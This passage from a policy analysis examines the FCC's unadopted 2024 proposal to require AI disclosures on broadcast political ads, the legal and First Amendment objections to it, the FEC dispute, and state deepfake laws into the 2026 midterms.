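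The uncertainty also affected state law. According to Public Citizen, most or all state deepfake laws exempted broadcasters because legislators expected Section 315(a) to override them. "All" was an overstatement. The FCC wrote only that some states explicitly exempted ads on broadcast stations, and Brooks Pierce's *States Legislate on Deepfakes in Political Ads* criticized some statutes for having no exception for candidates' ads. In such a state, the law could forbid a station to air a deepfake that federal law required it to air unchanged. A state with the exemption may regulate a deepfake online but not when it airs on television. Public Citizen concluded that the FCC was in effect already regulating AI in political ads, because the unresolved question was holding back both stations and states.

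In a footnote to its proposal, the FCC had tentatively agreed that neutral disclaimers were compatible with the section. Public Citizen argued that a disclaimer does not keep an ad off the air or favor a viewpoint. The group asked the FCC to issue the compatibility finding separately if it could not finish the rule before the 2024 election.

The argument that a label is not censorship is fairly strong. As the Washington State Legislature noted in a report on its own deepfake bill, the Supreme Court has understood censorship as examining expression to prevent its publication, and a label does not prevent publication. Text over a candidate's ad is harder to defend because it covers part of what the candidate chose to show. An announcement before the ad leaves it intact, so the timing Public Citizen preferred for viewers' sake was also the safer choice under Section 315(a).

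The number of state laws that such a finding could affect has grown. Only five states had a law on election deepfakes before 2024. In July 2024 the FCC counted eleven and Public Citizen counted twenty, apparently because the FCC's list left out everything enacted after March. By October 21, 2026, Public Citizen's *Tracker* listed 33 states that had enacted one. A court has struck down Hawaii's law and Massachusetts's expired in February 2025, which leaves 31. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* gave the same total in July 2026, though it noted that courts had also blocked laws in California.

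A finding about disclaimers would help most in states that require a label on any ad that uses AI. Other states require one only if the content is materially deceptive, so a station would have to judge the candidate's message, which is harder to describe as neutral. The finding would not help with the laws in Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas, which MultiState says prohibit deceptive political deepfakes even with a disclaimer. A station still could not refuse a candidate's ad to comply with those laws.

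## The objections to the ad rule, the replies, and what became of it

The main opponents of the ad rule filed comments in September 2024. They included two free speech groups, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) and the Institute for Free Speech, and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), which represents radio and television stations, also objected, as did the American Association of Political Consultants, which was also fighting the FCC's robocall proposal. The FCC's two Republican commissioners, Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington, had already dissented in July.

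These opponents objected to the label the FCC had chosen and, above all, to the FCC's claim that it had the authority to require one. Few of them defended deepfakes. The consultants' board had unanimously condemned them in May 2023, and NAB wrote that regulators should target deepfake ads instead of every ad made with AI.

### Whether Congress had given the FCC this power

The FCC relied mainly on Section 303(r) of the Communications Act, which lets it make rules in the public interest to carry out the Act's provisions. In its *Comments on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), the Institute for Free Speech called this circular because Section 303(r) helps the FCC enforce other parts of the Act, and no other part mentions AI. When Congress wanted disclaimers on political ads, it wrote them into law, as with the requirement that candidates say they approved an ad.

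FIRE's *Comments of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2024) cited as precedent *Motion Picture Association of America v. FCC*, a 2002 case in which a federal appeals court struck down FCC rules requiring narrated descriptions of television programs for blind viewers. The FCC had relied on Section 303(r) for those rules too. The court held that the FCC needs authority from Congress before it can consider what the public interest requires, and that its powers should be read narrowly where program content is concerned.

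The FCC also pointed to its existing rules on political ads. *Comments of the National Association of Broadcasters* (2024) answered that sponsorship identification tells the audience who paid for an ad, whereas an AI label describes the ad's content. Section 315 deals with political ads, but the FCC acknowledged in its proposal that the section's programming duties cover only candidates' ads. The FCC's authority over issue ads, including those from super PACs, was therefore weaker still.

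Public Citizen replied that Section 303(r) gave the FCC "ample authority" because the rule would protect the integrity of broadcasting and make campaign ads more transparent. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, called the plan a narrow update to the FCC's existing disclosure rules, according to Communications Daily's *Carr and Former FEC Chair Question FCC Authority on AI Political Ads* (2024). Public Citizen's comment did not mention the 2002 decision, and Lewis's reply did not address it. The Supreme Court had also just ruled, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. If the FCC had adopted the rule, it might well have lost in court on the question of its authority alone.

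Carr wrote in his *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024) that the FCC was claiming a right to regulate anything on air that might mislead people. "Why stop at AI? Why stop at political ads?" he asked. He noted that the proposal cited a 1960 policy that stations should take all reasonable measures against false or deceptive material. The proposed rule required only disclosure, but Carr was right that the FCC's legal theory had no obvious limit.

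### The dispute with the Federal Election Commission

Opponents also argued that the subject belonged to the FEC, which Public Citizen had petitioned first. That petition asked the FEC to apply an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation to deepfakes. It failed in June 2023, when the commissioners split 3–3 on whether to invite comments, according to Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* (2023). Public Citizen filed a second petition on July 13, and this time the FEC asked for comments and received more than 2,000.

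That petition was still pending when Rosenworcel announced the FCC's plan. FEC chairman Sean Cooksey, a Republican, objected within two weeks. Cooksey (2024) told her that the plan would invade the FEC's exclusive jurisdiction and "sow chaos among political campaigns". If the FCC went ahead, he wanted it to delay any rule until after the November 5 election.

To argue that the FEC had exclusive jurisdiction, Cooksey and Carr both quoted *Galliano v. United States Postal Service*, a 1988 appeals court decision that called the FEC "the exclusive administrative arbiter" of certain disclaimers. The full sentence, which the Institute for Free Speech quoted, refers to the disclaimers "of organizations soliciting political contributions". Cooksey and Carr ended their quotations before those words and wrote "for political communications" instead, which makes the decision sound broader than it was.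 *Galliano* was about fundraising mail, and it is a stretch to apply it to a label about how a television ad was made. The FCC's rule would also have covered state and local races, where the FEC has no power to require disclosures.

The FEC's Democratic vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, disagreed with Cooksey three days later. Weintraub (2024) wrote that no single agency could deal with every aspect of AI in elections, and that FEC and FCC rules could complement each other. She added that the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 had specifically authorized the FCC to regulate some disclaimers. Cooksey had apparently overlooked that provision, since his letter called a different one the only one in the Act relating to the FCC. But it would not have helped the FCC much because, as FIRE pointed out, it only sets conditions that candidates must meet to get a station's lowest ad rate.

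Carr also said that the FCC's plan mirrored Public Citizen's petition to the FEC. The two were quite different, though an advertiser could have complied with both. Public Citizen wanted the FEC to treat deliberate deception as illegal, while the FCC proposed to label AI content whether or not it deceived anyone.

When Cooksey proposed in August 2024 to study the subject before making rules, Weissman called the idea of waiting for the fraud to happen "preposterous" in Public Citizen's *FEC Should Reverse Dangerous Decision To Not Regulate Deepfakes*. On September 19, the day many of the comments on the FCC's rule arrived, the FEC formally declined to open a rulemaking on the petition. According to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), the agency instead adopted an interpretive rule, which sets out how it reads existing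 law. Under that reading, the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology somebody uses. The vote was 5–1, according to AAPC's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*.

This left open the main question of whether deepfakes break the law that forbids a candidate from posing as speaking or acting for a rival in a way that damages the rival. Public Citizen argued that a candidate does this by using a deepfake to make a rival appear to say things they never said. The FEC said it would decide case by case. In Public Citizen's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, a response to the draft, Weissman complained that the agency had settled "a question that was never in doubt".

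In a concurring statement, Cooksey said he feared that a rule would exceed the FEC's own authority and thought the agency had too little experience with AI to write one, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*. In a newspaper article that Americans for Prosperity quoted to the FCC, he said that the FCC also lacked expertise in AI and that Congress should handle the matter. The view that only the FEC may regulate campaign disclaimers is consistent with the view that its powers do not extend to AI, but in practice the two together meant that neither agency would act. Congress had not passed any of the bills before it.

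### Whether the label would be compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. FIRE argued that the AI announcement was compelled speech, and that a rule for political ads alone was based on their content. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such rules, under which the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. The announcement would be factual, but the Supreme Court has held that compelled statements of fact burden speech just as compelled opinions do.

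Public Citizen relied on cases in which the Court had applied "exacting scrutiny", a somewhat easier test for disclosure rules. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld a requirement that televised election ads name whoever was responsible for them. It reasoned that disclosure doesn't prevent anyone from speaking and restricts speech less than a ban. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the Court upheld a law that made public the names of people who sign referendum petitions, and said that a state's interest in election integrity goes beyond fighting fraud.

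Both cases were about who was taking part in politics. Americans for Prosperity argued that the Court had accepted only two reasons for compelling political disclosure, to prevent corruption and to tell voters who is trying to influence their lawmakers, and that disclosing the use of AI software does neither. FIRE added that in *Citizens United* the duty fell on political speakers, while the FCC would put it on stations. It cited *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), in which an appeals court ruled against a Maryland law that made online platforms publish information about political ads, partly because the law burdened the platforms instead of the advertisers.

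With a cloned voice, it is harder to separate who is speaking from how the ad was made. If an ad shows a fake senator confessing to a crime, a label tells viewers that the senator is not speaking, which is close to the kind of information *Citizens United* allowed the government to require. A label on an AI-generated crowd would not tell viewers anything about who is speaking. Public Citizen's constitutional argument therefore supports a rule about imitations of real people better than it supports a rule using either its own definition or the FCC's.

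The two sides also disagreed about whether rebuttal would be enough. FIRE thought the press would expose a politician who used a deceptive deepfake, and that the FCC had offered only speculation about the harm. Public Citizen repeated that deepfakes are hard to rebut, and cited *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a shaving cream commercial. The Court found it deceptive to tell viewers they were seeing a test for themselves when they were watching a mock-up. That finding describes the harm of a deepfake well, but the Constitution protects political ads more strongly than commercials.

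Court decisions on state laws since then have favored the opponents, though none involved the FCC's label. In October 2024, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election deepfakes. The maker of the Harris video that Musk had shared brought the case. The law would have let him keep a parody online with a label, but the judge found that a label of the required size would fill the screen and obscure the message. The judge held the law unconstitutional in 2025, and another court has struck down Hawaii's. The FCC's label was much smaller, so it might have fared better against that objection. But it would have applied whether or not an ad was deceptive, and a label for harmless ads is harder to justify as protection against deception.

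### A label on television but not online

All the main opponents complained that the rule would leave out the internet. AAPC warned of a "false sense of security", since viewers used to labels on television might take an unlabeled ad on YouTube or TikTok to be authentic. If the same ad appeared in both places with a label in only one, people might also distrust the labeled version. Carr made the same point, adding that people do not think about which agency regulates the screen they are watching.

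Public Citizen replied that the Supreme Court had rejected a similar complaint in *Citizens United*, about a disclosure rule that covered broadcast ads but not other media. That answers the legal objection well, but it is not evidence of how viewers would behave, and the consultants had no such evidence either. Viewers would be misled in this way only if they had noticed the labels on television and assumed the same rule applied online.

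NAB worried partly that advertisers might move their money online if only broadcast ads had to carry what sounded like a warning. It also doubted that stations needed the rule, since there were "few, if any" examples of deepfake political ads on broadcast stations. Airtime costs money, and a broadcast ad is harder to share than a social media post. NAB also said that stations could quickly take an ad down after a valid complaint. This is true of ads from outside groups but not of candidates' ads, which Section 315(a) protects.

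NAB wanted Congress to close the gap with one law for all media, because the FCC could not regulate them all. Such a law would be a better solution, but the proposal was also a reason to do nothing until Congress acted.

### What labels do to viewers and advertisers

Opponents predicted that the label itself would mislead people. AAPC imagined two ads running back to back. The first is a positive ad that carries a label because its makers used AI to adjust the candidate's hair color. The second attacks that candidate with misleading stock photos and editing, but has no label because its makers didn't use AI. Viewers might well trust the second ad more. FIRE called the label a "scarlet letter". Carr expected lawyers to advise putting it on every ad to be safe, and viewers would then learn nothing from it.

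Public Citizen had tried to meet this objection by proposing to exempt minor edits. That would have resolved the hair color problem but not the problem of misleading stock photos, which no rule about AI can address. NAB used such proposed changes against the plan, pointing out that even supporters disagreed with the FCC's definition and with one another, according to TV Technology's *NAB Tells FCC Its Plan for Political AI Disclosure Can’t Stand*.

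AAPC also said that the four-second AI label and the existing statement that the candidate approved the ad would together take up nearly eight seconds of a 30-second ad. This is a fair complaint about radio, where someone would have to read the label aloud. On television, the station could show the text while the ad continued, so the campaign would lose part of the screen but no time.

Neither side gave the FCC test results showing how the label would affect viewers. FIRE cited a YouGov poll in which many Americans were worried about deepfakes, but that is little evidence of how they would respond to a label. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed more than 1,000 people ads from fictional candidates, some with an AI label and some without, and asked what they thought of the candidates and the ads. Labels generally hurt the candidate who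 ran the ad, whether the use of AI was deceptive or harmless. In attack ads, they hurt the attacker more than the target.

These results support the consultants' fear that a label would risk "poisoning the well". They could also encourage Public Citizen, because a campaign that expects to lose votes over a label has a reason not to make a deepfake. But a label would do similar harm to a campaign that uses AI to translate its candidate's speech into Spanish. The experiment also could not show whether a label stops people from believing a forged scene of a politician they already know, which is what Public Citizen most wanted it to do.

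Carr and FIRE also expected campaigns to abuse the complaint process. Carr predicted that political opponents would file a flood of reports of undisclosed AI. Public Citizen's requirement of compelling evidence would have screened out some of these reports, but stations would have had to judge that evidence, often within days of an election.

### No vote, and a new chairman

The FCC had wanted to finish the rule before the 2024 election. *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election* (Neenan, 2024) reported that by early October Carr no longer expected it to. Supporters and opponents still had until October 11 to answer each other's comments, which left less than four weeks before the election. The FCC did not vote on the rule before the election. It also did not issue the separate finding on Section 315(a) that Public Citizen had requested.

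Donald Trump won the election and chose Carr, who had written the longer of the two dissents, to lead the FCC from January 20, 2025. The agency has not adopted the proposal. Carr did not oppose using the public interest standard in general. The Broadcast Law Blog wrote that month that he wanted to re-examine what the standard requires of broadcasters, which he thought might help restore trust in the news media.

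On December 3, 2025, the FCC closed 2,048 inactive proceedings, the most it had ever closed at once, according to Radio Ink's *FCC Ends 2,000 Dormant Dockets, Keeps Radio Reforms in Play*. It is unclear whether the AI ad proceeding was one of them. Stations are unaffected either way because the rule never took effect. If the FCC did close the proceeding, a future commission that wanted the rule would have to reopen it or start a new one.

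### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

No federal rule required broadcasters to label AI in political ads during the 2026 midterms. Stations still had to say who had paid for an ad and record it in their political files, and the FEC could still pursue fraudulent misrepresentation in federal races. Federal law did not yet regulate deepfake ads as such, the law firm Wiley noted in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), so regulation was otherwise left to the states.

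State laws differ in whom they bind and when they apply. California requires political committees to label ads that they generated or substantially altered with AI, which puts the duty on the advertiser, as FIRE had said any such rule should. Many states' laws apply only close to an election, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that threatens to withhold broadband funding from states with AI laws his administration considers unlawful. The Nevada Broadcasters Association's *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters* (2025) warned that the order might affect laws on AI in political ads.

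By the fall of 2026, AI ads were common. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, wrote that many of the ads did not disclose their use of AI, and blamed the patchwork of state laws. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, also reported that state laws had not solved the problem, and that some attack ads were more obviously fake than others.

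A radio ad in the Massachusetts governor's race shows how an ad could escape all of these rules. Brian Shortsleeve, a candidate in the Republican primary, used AI to imitate the voice of the Democratic governor, Maura Healey, saying things about the state's economy that she had never said. Political Bytes' *AI-generated ads are trickling into political campaigns* (2026), which draws on a review by NBC News, reports that the ad had no explicit AI disclosure. A caption, which radio listeners could not see, presented the ad as what Healey's radio ads would sound like.

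The FEC had no authority because this was a state race, and Massachusetts's deepfake law had already expired. The FCC's rule would have required an announcement under either its own definition or Public Citizen's, if Shortsleeve's campaign answered the station truthfully. Without the rule, the main protection for listeners was the old requirement to say who had paid for the ad, which might have led an attentive listener to wonder why Healey's opponent had paid for an ad in which she spoke.
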